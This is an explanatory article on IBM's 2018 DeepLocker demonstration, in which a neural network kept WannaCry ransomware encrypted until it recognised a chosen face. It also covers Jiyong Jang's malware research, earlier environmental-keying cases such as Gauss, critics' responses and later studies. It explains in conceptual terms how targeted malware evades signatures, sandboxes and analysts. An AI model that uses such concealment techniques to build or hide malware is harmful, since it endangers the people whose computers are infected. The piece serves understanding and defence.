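# Jiyong Jang and IBM's DeepLocker demonstration of AI-powered targeted malware

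## Jiyong Jang's early research and how malware hid before 2018

Jiyong Jang is a computer security researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. In August 2018, Jang and two IBM colleagues, Dhilung Kirat and Marc Ph. Stoecklin, presented DeepLocker at Black Hat USA, a security conference. DeepLocker hid known ransomware inside a video-conferencing program, and a neural network kept the ransomware locked until one chosen person appeared on the computer's camera. The researchers built it as a proof of concept to show that such an attack was possible, and did not mean it for use.

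Malware is software written to harm or spy on the people whose computers it runs on. The part that does the damage is the payload. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attackers then demand money to restore them. Some malware runs its payload immediately, while other malware first checks for a trigger condition, such as a certain date or a certain person sitting at the computer. DeepLocker used a neural network for this check. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as numbers, so an analyst can learn little about how it reaches a decision by reading its code. DeepLocker is an example of an AI-embedded attack because the network was part of the malware itself. Criminals who use AI to write a deceptive email are carrying out an AI-aided attack, though the malware they send with it may contain no AI.

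### Jang's research up to 2018

Most of Jang's publications before DeepLocker were about catching malware or finding flaws before attackers do. Jang earned a bachelor's degree in 2005 and a master's in 2007 at Yonsei University in South Korea, then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate. Academic Tree's *Jiyong Jang* lists David Brumley as the doctoral adviser.

Jang's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Software Security Analysis to Millions of Malicious Programs* (2013), addresses the volume of new malware. People were reporting over a million new malicious programs a day, far more than analysts could read. Attackers had generated most of them automatically from existing malware. If a computer can sort each day's programs into families of near-copies, analysts can start with the few that belong to no family.

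The sorting itself takes a lot of computation, because a million programs make about half a trillion pairs to compare. BitShred, which Jang, Brumley and Shobha Venkataraman presented in 2011, sped up each comparison through feature hashing, which reduced a program's features to a compact string of bits that computers can compare very quickly. According to the thesis, its techniques ran about ten times as fast as earlier systems. They also identified the features that members of a family shared, and further algorithms estimated which variant had descended from which.

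ReDeBug, from 2012, applied similar thinking to ordinary software. Programmers copy code between projects, and when somebody later fixes a flaw in the original, the fix often never reaches the copies. In the magazine *;login:* that year, Jang, Woo and Brumley described a sound-file library whose developers had fixed a dangerous flaw in July 2009. More than 800 days later, 93 copies of the faulty code were still in circulation, some of them in widely used media players. ReDeBug took a published fix, worked out what the code had looked like before it, and searched other programs for the same run of lines, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. It was cruder than rival methods that tried to interpret the code, and it missed copies that somebody had reworded, but it was fast and worked across many programming languages.

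In *ReDeBug*, Jang, Agrawal and Brumley (2012) checked 2.1 billion lines of code against 376 security repairs and found 15,546 unrepaired copies of the flawed code. That number somewhat overstates the danger, since a copied flaw can sit in code that never runs or behind a check that makes it harmless. The team reported 1,532 of the copies to the maintainers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and developers had confirmed 145 as real bugs by the time of publication. The team also warned that an attacker with one laptop and a prepared database could find thousands of vulnerable programs within minutes of a repair's release.

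Jang was publishing with Stoecklin by 2014 and also with Kirat by 2016, according to the dblp bibliography *Jiyong Jang*. An earlier IBM biography, also titled *Jiyong Jang*, describes Jang as manager of the company's Cyber Security Intelligence team. Much of Jang's work now concerned network traffic, including hidden channels in the system that translates website names into addresses and what failed web requests reveal about infected machines.

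The best example is BAYWATCH (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016), a system that all three of the later DeepLocker presenters worked on. Malware on an infected computer typically contacts a server that the attackers control, at intervals, to get instructions. Security researchers call this beaconing. It is hard to spot because harmless programs do the same thing when they check for updates, and because attackers disguise the timing. BAYWATCH passed traffic records through eight steps that filtered out legitimate beaconing and left a short list for people to investigate. Hu, Jang and colleagues tested it on more than 30 billion events, collected over five months on a company network with over 130,000 devices, and reported that it exposed infections that conventional tools may overlook. The method can detect malware without recognising its code, but only if the malware beacons.

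A 2018 paper, *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, is closer to DeepLocker. Training a good neural network takes data, computing power and skill, so a finished network is worth stealing, and its owner may need to prove the theft. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, including Jang and Stoecklin, trained networks to give a secret response to pictures carrying the owner's mark. The owner chose the response in advance, and the marked networks performed as well as before on ordinary pictures. The method identified the marked networks every time in tests on two standard sets of images.

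Stoecklin told VentureBeat, for *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*, that earlier methods required access to the stolen network's parameters, whereas IBM's needed only to send it queries over the internet. The method did not work on stolen networks kept offline, and it did not stop people from reconstructing a network by querying it at length. Both the watermarked network and the one in DeepLocker behave unremarkably until they receive a chosen input. This similarity suggests a connection between the projects but does not establish that one grew out of the other.

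### How malware hid, and how defenders answered

Signature-based detection, the oldest widely used defence, finds malware by matching its code against known patterns. It is quick and rarely raises false alarms, but it depends on someone having seen the code before. Attackers therefore use programs that automatically rewrite or repackage malware, producing endless versions that do the same damage but look different to a scanner. Most of the million new programs a day in Jang's thesis were produced this way. One response was to match programs by similarity, as BitShred did.

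Encrypting the payload hides more, because the data looks random and a scanner has no pattern to match until the program runs. The practice is routine. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, lists many hacking groups that encrypt or encode their payloads. For most of this malware, though, encryption only delays the analyst. The program has to decrypt the payload before running it, so it must carry or fetch the key, and an analyst who follows the program step by step will find the key too.

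Analysts can also let the suspect program decrypt itself, which takes less work. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and watch what it does. Sandboxes are used with behaviour-based detection, which identifies malware by its actions, such as encrypting many files at once, so disguising the code does not hide the malware.

Attackers responded by writing malware that looked for signs of a test machine and did nothing harmful if it found any. Defenders then built sandboxes that resembled ordinary computers more closely, and the two sides have been adjusting to each other ever since. But however refined such a check becomes, it is still an instruction in the program, so an analyst can read it, see what it tests for, and alter the program to proceed as though the test had come out the other way.

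Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, showed how this weakness could hurt an attacker with a single target. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* describes it as the first software of its type to cause physical damage. It travelled on USB sticks to reach equipment with no internet connection, and it looked for particular settings that identified the industrial system it was meant for. On any other computer the destructive part stayed inactive, which helps an attacker because behaviour-based detection then has little activity to observe.

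But Stuxnet's makers had left the check and the payload readable. According to the cryptography blog post *On Gauss* (2012), researchers soon took the code apart and worked out which settings it was looking for. On 15 July 2010, a flood of junk traffic crippled the mailing lists where specialists in industrial control systems were discussing Stuxnet. The post presumes that Stuxnet's operators were responsible but offers no proof.

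### Keys that the program does not carry

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) had described a way around the readable check twelve years earlier. The paper was mainly about legitimate programs that people send across other people's computers to do work for them. The owner of each computer can inspect everything such a program contains, so in the paper's example, an inventor who sends one to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze button reveals the invention to whoever runs the database.

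Their answer was to encrypt the program's instructions with a key that the program does not contain and can derive only from features of its intended target or environment. This is called environmental keying. To let the program recognise the right data without holding a copy of it, they borrowed from the way computers check passwords. A well-designed login system stores the result of a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse, instead of the password itself. It then applies the same function to whatever the user enters and compares the results. The program can check the data it finds in the same way. In the patent example, the database's owner could watch the search program run and would learn what it was seeking only if the database already held a description of the idea.

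The program cannot read its own instructions until the right data appears, which is why the paper's title refers to "clueless agents." Riordan and Schneier compared them to the sleeper agents of *The Manchurian Candidate*, a Cold War thriller about a man who does not know he has a mission. They also saw defensive uses, such as an alarm system that keeps its detection rules encrypted until the relevant attack occurs, so that intruders cannot study the rules beforehand. Another design kept instructions locked until a set date, with a server supplying the missing part of the key. They designed it so that a court could have the server unlock one suspicious program without exposing everyone else's.

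They also described a "directed virus", which would carry special instructions that run only inside one organisation's network. Anyone who examined a copy without knowing the target organisation would be unable to read those instructions. They call this application malicious at one point, and in their conclusion they mention directed viruses "both good and bad". According to a footnote, Riordan had by then moved to IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, so the idea had a coincidental connection to IBM twenty years before the Black Hat talk on DeepLocker.

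The paper states that this protection has limits. Anyone who has both the program and the surroundings that unlock it, such as the victim's computer, can read everything. Analysts elsewhere can try to guess the key. If it comes from a company's name, they can try a list of companies, just as password thieves try the words in a dictionary. Environmental keying works better when there are more possibilities to try, and the paper suggests several ways to increase that number.

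In 2012 the method turned up in a real and apparently state-run operation. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered Gauss, a spying program that collected browser passwords, online banking credentials and details of the machines it infected. Kaspersky (2012) had counted more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year. Most of Gauss could be analysed, but one module, carried on USB sticks, had a payload that nobody could read. ICS-CERT and US-CERT, two US government cybersecurity teams, wrote in a notice that the module resembled Stuxnet and that the payload's function was unknown.

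Kaspersky's researchers understood how the Gauss payload was encrypted. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that the program derived the key from features of the victim's system, including the names of installed programs. The code accepted only a name that began with an unusual symbol or a letter from an extended alphabet such as Arabic or Hebrew, which narrowed the search. The researchers tried millions of combinations without success, and in August 2012 they published samples of the encrypted data and asked the public for help. They judged that the payload was large enough to contain code for an attack on industrial equipment like the one in Stuxnet, but this was only an inference from its size and the attackers' precautions.

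Opinions differed on how the encryption might be broken. Kaspersky thought simple guessing was hopeless and appealed to world-class cryptographers for help, but *On Gauss* argued that the encryption itself would hold and that anyone who got in would do so by guessing names rapidly on graphics processors, or by luck. A reader commented that a password-guessing program adapted to Gauss was already available. No successful decryption appears to have become public since, so the more pessimistic view has held up so far, although an intelligence agency that succeeded would have had little reason to announce it.

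A captured copy of Stuxnet reveals more than a captured copy of Gauss. Stuxnet's check for its target is readable, so an analyst can identify the target from the program, then skip the check and watch the payload run. Gauss uses environmental keying, so skipping the check leaves the payload encrypted, and the key is not in the program. The analyst can still learn what kind of information the program gathers and warn people about a program that gathers it, but can't learn who the target is or what will happen to them until someone finds the right machine or guesses correctly.

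However, the method works only if the input is exactly the same each time. A folder name always gives the same key because its characters don't change between readings, but changing a single letter would give a useless key. Riordan and Schneier's patent search had this problem in its simplest form, since it would miss the smoke detector if the database had worded the description differently. A person's face is much harder to use, because two photographs of it taken a second apart are never identical as data.

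## What IBM demonstrated and warned of at Black Hat in 2018

A neural network can learn to recognise one person in new photographs, which is how a phone can unlock for its owner in different light and from different angles. This makes it possible to use a face as a key, as Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin did in the demonstration IBM (2018) described in a blog post.

The three researchers had an hour at Black Hat from 5 p.m. on Thursday 9 August, according to the conference listing for Kirat and Jang's *DeepLocker* (2018). Two previews, eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* and Menn's Reuters story *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level* (2018), gave the date as Wednesday 8 August, the day IBM published the blog post. Stoecklin wrote the post in the first person and gave nearly all the interviews. Kirat explained a few technical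 points to eWEEK, and none of the coverage quotes Jang.

### How the face unlocked the ransomware

The payload was WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world in 2017. Antivirus companies had had a year to learn its code, so a scanner that could read the payload should have recognised it.

While running, the program fed camera snapshots to the network and used the network's output as the key. If the target was in front of the camera, the key was correct, and the program decrypted WannaCry, which started encrypting the victim's files. Any other face produced the wrong key, so the payload stayed encrypted and the video call continued as normal. An analyst could not unlock the payload by altering the program to treat everyone as the target, because the altered program would still lack the key.

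Kirat told eWEEK that IBM had written custom code and trained the network beforehand, which implies that the network had finished learning before the program reached anyone's computer. He added that many ordinary applications include neural networks, so finding one in a video-conferencing program would not in itself be suspicious.

Stoecklin told eWEEK that DeepLocker was entirely self-contained. The same sentence of the article says "it does need to call out to the internet" to deliver its payload, which contradicts that description. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, since the writer had just explained that watching for outgoing connections would not catch DeepLocker. If so, a system such as BAYWATCH, which looks for beaconing, would have had no beaconing to detect while DeepLocker was waiting.

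### What the program concealed

IBM described three layers of concealment. An analyst who had only the neural network would struggle to work out what kind of target it responded to, such as a face, a voice or a place. An analyst who guessed that it responded to faces would still not know whose. The payload was encrypted, so the analyst also could not tell whether it would encrypt files, steal them or do something else.

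In practice, the first layer is the weakest, because an analyst normally has the whole program, not just the network. Anyone who sees the program passing camera images to the network knows that the target is something visible. IBM seems to have allowed for this, since in its example the analyst would struggle to tell whether the network was looking for "people's faces or some other visual clues".

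Stoecklin wrote in the post that even very recent targeted malware relied on triggers that a skilled analyst could find, and gave Stuxnet as the example. That was true of Stuxnet but not of Gauss, which had used environmental keying six years earlier and which the post does not mention. DeepLocker improved on Gauss by not requiring the input to match exactly, so a face or voice could serve as the trigger.

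SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* reports that IBM suggested several other identifying details, including a journalist's writing style. IBM said that a few such details, combined with a location and an internet address, could identify anyone in the world.

How well this protects the payload depends on what the defenders already suspect. IBM's post does not give the length of the key, so this example assumes 128 bits, a common size in modern encryption. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, far longer than the age of the universe.

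A company's security staff might have a copy of the program, realise that it responds to faces, and suspect that the target is one of the company's 10,000 employees. They could then show the program a photograph of each employee instead of trying the 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, because the network will turn the right face into the right key. At one photograph a second, the search would take less than three hours, or a little over two days with 20 photographs of each person in case some are poor. With about 10,000 candidates, the secret has about 13 bits of security instead of 128.

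So the secrecy depends on the defenders not knowing whom to suspect. If the target does not work for the company, no employee's photograph will trigger the program, and the staff cannot tell whether they tested the wrong people or whether the trigger is not a face at all. Stoecklin's claim that nobody could list all the possible trigger conditions is reasonable for a defender who starts with no suspicions, but much less convincing when the program turns up inside one organisation or in software that only a small profession uses.

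IBM's team used publicly available pictures of a sample target, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management, and Biometric Update pointed out that social media sites hold many such images. These photographs make the attack easier, but they also help defenders, who can collect them too.

An attacker can also choose a broader trigger, but the malware is then harder to keep secret. In *How hackers can use AI to hide their malware and target you*, Dickson raised the possibility that attackers with political motives would target people of a certain race, gender or religion. Such malware would unlock for many people, quite possibly including an analyst examining it.

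### What a staged demonstration can show

If the demonstration worked as IBM described, it showed that a small team could combine public AI tools with known malware techniques and use a person's face to unlock a payload, but it could not establish how reliably this would work outside the demonstration.

In the official abstract for *DeepLocker* (2018), the IBM Research team promised a live demonstration and said that antivirus engines and sandboxes did not detect the disguised ransomware. Neither the abstract nor the blog post names the products IBM tried or gives a detection rate. The claim is still plausible, because the payload was encrypted and the program would behave like ordinary video-conferencing software in a sandbox unless the target's face appeared on camera.

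But these results concern the period before the program finds its target. Once WannaCry is running, it has to encrypt files like any other ransomware, and the security company G DATA (2018) argued that behaviour-based detection would easily recognise it. IBM did not report in either text how behaviour-based tools performed after the payload started.

The abstract also states that the payload unlocks "if—and only if" the program reaches its target, which is a demanding standard for face recognition. Stoecklin asked readers to imagine millions of people downloading the program. If the network mistook one user in a million for the target (again, an invented figure), five million downloads would set off the ransomware on about five wrong computers. Each mistake would harm a bystander and could give investigators a decrypted payload to study. If the network failed to recognise the target, for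 example in a dark room, the payload would stay locked until it did.

Measured error rates would help settle this. The presentation's slides mention a test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of more than 13,000 photographs that researchers use to compare face-recognition systems, but IBM's blog post and abstract give no results from it. The audience may have had similar concerns. In Black Hat's recording, *DeepLocker*, the chapters after questions begin are titled "Computational Cost", "Attribute Targeting" and "Face Detection".

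The demonstration also began with the hacked program already on the victim's computer, and getting it there may be the hardest part of a real attack. IBM suggested to SecurityWeek that attackers could tamper with popular software before users download it. Attackers had already done this to CCleaner, a computer cleanup program, and millions of people had downloaded the infected version. DeepLocker would have hidden the purpose of such an attack and limited the damage to chosen people, but the attackers would still have had to break into a software company first.

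### IBM's warnings

Stoecklin's main warning was that the components for such an attack were freely available. Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that attackers could "very easily and very quickly weaponize existing AI tools", and the article added that nobody would need to invent anything new. Stoecklin repeated the point in an interview that accompanied Dark Reading's *AI-Based POC, DeepLocker, Could Conceal Targeted Attacks* (2018), published on 23 August. According to the quotation in Bizety's *IBM Research and the Looming Threat of AI-Powered Cyber-Attacks*, the team built DeepLocker to show how easily open-source AI could be combined with existing types of attack.

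The demonstration is better evidence that the tools were available than that they were easy to use. All three presenters had doctorates and worked in a corporate research laboratory, and they still had to write custom code. A less experienced group might have managed it too, but IBM did not test that.

Stoecklin also warned that precise targeting would no longer be only for governments. Malware like DeepLocker could pass through millions of computers undetected, as a state's malware might, but it was "feasible in the civilian and commercial realms". His warning is persuasive about recognising the target. However, Stuxnet's makers also needed detailed knowledge of the industrial equipment they were attacking and a way to reach it, neither of which free face-recognition software provides.

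Stoecklin wrote on 8 August that it was "only a matter of time" before criminals combined these tools, and that IBM would not be surprised if someone had already done so. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, Stoecklin said that such an attack might already have happened and that people would see one "two or three years from now", meaning 2020 or 2021.

The first half of that forecast is hard to disprove, because malware that works as IBM described would leave little sign of itself before it reached its target. Stoecklin told Dickson that such attacks, if they were under way, would be extremely challenging to detect. Reuters likewise suggested that perhaps nobody had caught AI-driven malware because it was too good to catch. By that reasoning, a lack of cases can never count against the warning. The second half can be tested, because it predicts that people will see such an attack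 and gives a rough date.

According to Dickson, Stoecklin thought the likely victims of AI-powered malware were specific "high value" targets and did not regard it as a threat to the general public for the time being. This is consistent with the talk of millions of infections, because nearly all of those computers would carry the program without being damaged.

Some of IBM's warnings went beyond what DeepLocker did. In the blog post, Stoecklin wrote that AI could learn the rules that security tools follow and evade them, and that it allowed attacks to act "autonomously and adaptively". DeepLocker's network recognised a target, but IBM did not describe it as analysing the defences around it or changing its approach. The demonstration is therefore not evidence that malware can adapt to its surroundings, which would be harder to achieve.

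Warnings about AI-aided attacks also differ from warnings about AI-embedded ones. Stoecklin told Dickson that the security community widely believed large criminal gangs were already using AI to help launch and spread their attacks. Those attacks are AI-aided if the malware itself contains no AI, whereas DeepLocker was AI-embedded.

An AI-embedded attack leaves investigators a neural network to examine, even if they cannot make sense of it, while an AI-aided attack may leave nothing in the malware to show that AI was involved. The difference also affects how to judge the 2018 forecast, which Stoecklin made while discussing DeepLocker. In *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, IBM reported finding malware in early 2026 that AI had probably written. This AI-aided attack supports the broad warning that criminals would take up AI, but it is not an example of malware that uses a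 neural network to lock its payload.

### Why IBM built it

IBM justified making new malware by arguing that defenders should not have to wait for criminals to do it first. Stoecklin compared the work to medicine, in which researchers have to examine a virus to create a vaccine. Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that the group's main job was to develop AI for defence, but "we also need to understand where attackers are going." In April 2018, at the RSA security conference, IBM had presented ways an attacker could manipulate machine-learning systems.

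IBM said the briefing was meant to raise awareness that such threats were coming "very soon", demonstrate that attackers could already get past common defences, and explain how to reduce the risk. The company told eWEEK that it did not want to promote fear, and Stoecklin said that IBM had not seen attackers use anything like DeepLocker. The team promised in the briefing's abstract to share countermeasures as well as technical details.

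The vaccine comparison is inexact because medical researchers usually study a virus that is already making people ill, whereas IBM had no captured example of this kind of malware and made one. A closer comparison is a laboratory that creates a new strain because it expects a similar one to emerge naturally. The case for creating such a threat depends on how likely it is to appear anyway and on how much the work teaches defenders compared with attackers.

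IBM answered the first question by saying that the AI tools and malware techniques were already public. If so, the talk gave capable attackers little they could not have worked out themselves, though it may have given the idea to people who had not thought of it. The benefit to defenders is harder to assess because IBM's public account did not include detection or error rates. A security company could learn from it that it should prepare for such an attack, but not how often its existing products would miss one.

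## How the press, security firms and researchers judged DeepLocker

Reporters wrote much of the early coverage of DeepLocker before the talk, so they relied on IBM's blog post and interviews. Menn opened his Reuters story of 8 August by warning that a "nightmare scenario", AI programs that can learn to evade even the best defences, "may already have arrived". IBM's demonstration was narrower, because its network had learned to recognise a face, not to evade defences.

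The rest of the story, as Carrier Management ran it, was more careful. It said that nobody had yet claimed to have caught malware that clearly relied on machine learning. Besides DeepLocker, its only working example was an "entry-level" program that tried several kinds of attack in turn, which the defence researcher Kevin Hodges had shown at a New York hacker conference. Hodges's program was closer to the nightmare scenario than DeepLocker, but it was also a researcher's demonstration.

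Jon DiMaggio, a senior threat analyst at the security company Symantec, told Reuters "I absolutely do believe we're going there" and expected such malware to be much harder to detect. The opinion carries some weight because it came from outside IBM, but it was a forecast, and nothing in the story suggests that DiMaggio had examined DeepLocker. Silicon UK's *IBM DeepLocker Turns AI Into Hacking Weapon* repeated the quotation.

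Some headlines went well beyond the evidence. Paganini's *DeepLocker – AI-powered malware are already among us* (2018), published by Security Affairs on 9 August, describes no actual attack and mostly quotes IBM's blog post. Bitdefender, another security software company, called DeepLocker "an all-new breed of malware" in *DeepLocker: new breed of malware that uses AI to fly under the radar* (2018), a phrase that closely follows IBM's own.

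SecurityWeek interviewed Stoecklin and also quoted a critic. Its writer speculated that if Stuxnet's makers had hidden the payload as DeepLocker did, Stuxnet would almost certainly never have escaped or been understood. The writer is wrong about the escape, because Stuxnet escaped by copying itself from computer to computer, and a locked payload would not have stopped that. It is plausible that Stuxnet would never have been understood, since nobody outside the operation seems to have read the Gauss payload.

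### Could such malware be too good to catch?

A lack of cases cannot disprove Menn's suggestion that AI-driven malware was too good to catch, but it is some evidence about how common such attacks could be. If investigators had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each attack (an invented figure) and attackers had carried out 50, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.5%, so finding none would be good evidence against widespread use. With only five attacks, the chance of missing them all would be 59%, and finding none would mean very little. But if investigators had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering each attack, they would probably miss all 50. Anyone who says the malware is too good to catch is assuming a very low chance of discovery, and nobody knows the real figure.

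Two years later, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol jointly published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The team searched VirusTotal, a large online collection of suspicious files, for malware containing traces of three popular machine-learning toolkits. The first few matches were false alarms, and a more precise search found nothing.

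The team counted a file as malicious only if at least two antivirus products had flagged it, which was a sensible way to avoid more false alarms. But IBM claimed that antivirus products did not detect DeepLocker, so the search would have excluded a program that worked as IBM described.

The team also checked Trend Micro's records for malware that connected to commercial AI services, and again found none. DeepLocker would not have appeared in those records either, because its neural network ran on the victim's own computer. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove such malware did not exist. The result is out of date for AI-embedded attacks in general, since Google has reported malware that uses a language model while it runs, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026).

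### The sceptics

G DATA, a German security company, published the most detailed criticism on 14 August 2018. In "Deeplocker: Interesting, but not yet a threat", the company praised IBM for presenting the work. It accepted that analysts could no longer see the program's logic by reading the code and would need new techniques. It also accepted that attackers could now use faces and voices to pick out a target.

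Ralf Benzmüller, a spokesman for G DATA's security laboratories, argued that DeepLocker's techniques would not protect the ransomware once it started. G DATA's software looked for programs that deleted the backup copies of files or suddenly began encrypting a lot of data without the user's involvement. It then stopped the program or asked the user whether the encryption was intentional.

Benzmüller also argued that defenders could recognise the AI itself, because a program that contains a neural network still uses files and software libraries that a scanner can identify. G DATA could therefore write signatures for them if such malware appeared. The article added that malware had been evading analysis for more than 30 years, and that attackers already had other ways to achieve the same result.

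Ilia Kolochenko, the chief executive of High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that there was "absolutely no reason for panic today". He said that criminals were already using machine learning to work more efficiently, but that AI was still far from outperforming a human hacker and would not invent substantially new techniques. He added that existing defences could deal with whatever it did produce.

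Kolochenko was mostly disputing a claim that IBM had not made, since DeepLocker did not invent attacks or compete with human hackers. SecurityWeek introduced him as doubting that DeepLocker would be undetectable, but he does not explain in the quotation how a defender would detect it. IBM's position on panic was close to his, as it had told eWEEK that it did not want to promote fear.

Like IBM, all these companies sell security products. Those developing AI for defence benefit if customers expect AI-powered attacks, while sellers of established products have an interest in persuading customers that they are already protected. G DATA's article recommends one of its own products and quotes Benzmüller as saying "you don't need a new AI engine to fend off AI-based attacks".

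A few months later, in late 2018, G DATA released DeepRay, which used a neural network to detect the outer layer that disguises ordinary malware, according to *Inside view*, a post from the company's blog. G DATA promised that DeepRay would "change the rules of the game". The company thus also used AI as a selling point once it had an AI product, though this does not contradict Benzmüller, because DeepRay's main purpose was to catch conventional malware.

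### What the neural network added

IBM's own description supports part of the argument that DeepLocker was not very new. In its abstract, IBM Research says the team combined AI and malware techniques "already being seen in the wild", but it also calls the result a "novel class" of attacks.

DeepLocker locked its payload with environmental keying, an old idea. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022), a study of how malware uses encryption to hide, found that the schemes that are hard to defeat all depend on this technique. The most notable real example is Gauss, which used it without a neural network.

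DeepLocker's neural network could use an inexact input such as a face, and it also gave analysts fewer clues. Analysts could tell from Gauss's code what kind of name the key came from, but the numbers in a neural network contain no such obvious hints. The disadvantage for the attacker is that defenders with a short list of possible targets can test photographs of them, as in the example of the 10,000 employees.

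G DATA's comparison of DeepLocker with older methods of concealment is only partly convincing. Its main example was packers, tools that wrap malware in a disguising layer, but a packed program normally unpacks itself in a sandbox, whereas DeepLocker's payload would stay locked. Gauss, which the article does not mention, would have been a much better precedent. DeepLocker did extend environmental keying, but it was less new than IBM's description suggests.

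### Is catching the payload early enough?

Benzmüller's argument is strongest for WannaCry, the ransomware IBM chose as its payload. Ransomware has to change many files before victims have reason to pay, so a tool that stops it after the first few dozen saves nearly all the files. G DATA did not report testing its software against DeepLocker, but there is no obvious reason why WannaCry would have behaved differently once unlocked.

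Other payloads need much less time. One that copies a single confidential document may finish before any security tool reacts, and stopping it afterwards does not undo the theft. SecurityWeek raised the possibility of a payload that wipes the target's computer, destroying the evidence too. Demonstrating either payload would have been a harder test of behaviour-based detection than using WannaCry.

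Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol similarly thought that security software could detect the attack on the target's computer once the program had decrypted its payload. They were more worried about all the other computers. Security companies usually learn about new malware by analysing captured copies, then write rules that protect everyone else. If the payload never unlocks for an analyst, nobody can write a rule based on what it does.

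How much this matters depends on whether the payload does anything new. G DATA's rule about mass encryption already existed and applied to any ransomware, so nobody needed to analyse DeepLocker first. A payload that behaved in unfamiliar ways might get past every existing rule. If it had only one target, a rule written after the attack would help only if the attackers reused the payload.

Recognising the AI components would allow defenders to act before the payload runs, but many legitimate programs contain neural networks too. A signature for a common machine-learning library would flag all of them. A signature for one malicious network would avoid this, but someone would first have to realise that the network was malicious. Benzmüller's suggestion is useful for finding more copies of a known attack, but much less useful for finding the first copy.

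### DeepLocker in later research

DeepLocker became a standard example in academic papers, but researchers rarely tested IBM's claims. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (2021) separates AI-aided attacks from AI-embedded ones and puts DeepLocker in the second group. It repeats the claim that three layers of concealment make DeepLocker hard to detect, but studies only AI-aided attacks.

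*A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) followed IBM's abstract almost word for word. IBM had written that the method would make the program "extremely challenging" to reverse engineer, or take apart to work out what it does. The survey changed this to "exceptionally challenging" but gave no new evidence.

The survey mentions DeepLocker when it discusses detecting attackers as they enter a network, and concludes that better detection at that point would help organisations identify similar threats. This is odd because a program like DeepLocker is designed to look harmless when it arrives. The survey describes the usual tools for monitoring networks and computers but does not explain how they would tell such a program apart from ordinary video-conferencing software.

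A more recent review, *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues, 2025), drew on an earlier survey for its mention of DeepLocker. The reviewers screened 470 publications and included 11. DeepLocker appears in their summary of one of these, a 2020 survey by Kaloudi and Li, as one item in a list of attack methods. They ran their searches in mid-2023, so the review's 2025 date is not a sign of new evidence about DeepLocker that year.

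Some researchers cited DeepLocker as a precedent while developing their own attacks, as in *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) and *Blackbox Trojanising of Deep Learning Models* (2020). IBM's blog post called the trigger conditions "almost impossible" to reverse engineer. *Blackbox Trojanising of Deep Learning Models* went further, claiming that using reverse engineering to build countermeasures "is not possible" because the network is a black box. This does not follow, since defenders can test photographs on a network they can't interpret.

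### DeepLocker in policy reports

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol discussed DeepLocker at more length than the surveys did. They gave another reason for an attacker to hide the check for the target in a neural network: a readable check can itself reveal that the program is targeted malware.

They did not test DeepLocker either, and parts of their account are inaccurate. They wrote that it identified its target by many attributes, including location and sound, but IBM's demonstration used only a face. They also presented it as a case of attackers subverting an existing AI system, although IBM had trained its own network for the purpose. They credited DeepLocker with turning the trigger into a key and did not mention that Gauss had done so years earlier.

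*Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), the other major policy report of that year, did not mention DeepLocker. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined each stage of a cyberattack. Its closest example was Emotet, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that some analysts suspected of using machine learning to recognise and avoid researchers' decoy machines.

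Their general argument still applies to DeepLocker. They expected attackers to adopt machine learning only where it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing tools. Malware could often use a computer's name, files or position in the network to confirm that it had reached its target, and an attacker who knew any of these had little reason to train a neural network to recognise the owner's face. Few people had expertise in both machine learning and hacking, which made the effort even harder to justify.

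They also identified a lack of data as an obstacle, because attackers often have to break into a network before they can collect training data. This is less of a problem for DeepLocker, which needed only photographs that anyone could find. A face would also be useful to an attacker who knows whom to target but not which computer that person uses. Such cases are probably uncommon, but the report's argument does not rule them out.

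Malware still uses simple checks. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of Lumma Stealer, which looks for a graphics processor before it acts. Hacking groups have taken up AI for other purposes. Maschmeyer (2026) acknowledged this in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* while predicting that defenders would gain more from AI, on the grounds that it is very good at detection but struggles with deception. DeepLocker is compatible with this view, because its network only had to recognise a face, and the deception depended on ordinary software that people had written around it.

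## Attacks and defences since 2018

Stoecklin's forecast implied that people would see an attack like DeepLocker by about 2021. Attackers have since used AI in several ways, but the documented cases differ from IBM's demonstration. Some criminals use a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that produces text and code, to write their malware. Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. AI agents, which can operate other software to carry out a task over many steps, have done much of the work of breaking into networks. DeepLocker used AI only to keep the payload locked until it recognised the target.

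### Malware and language models

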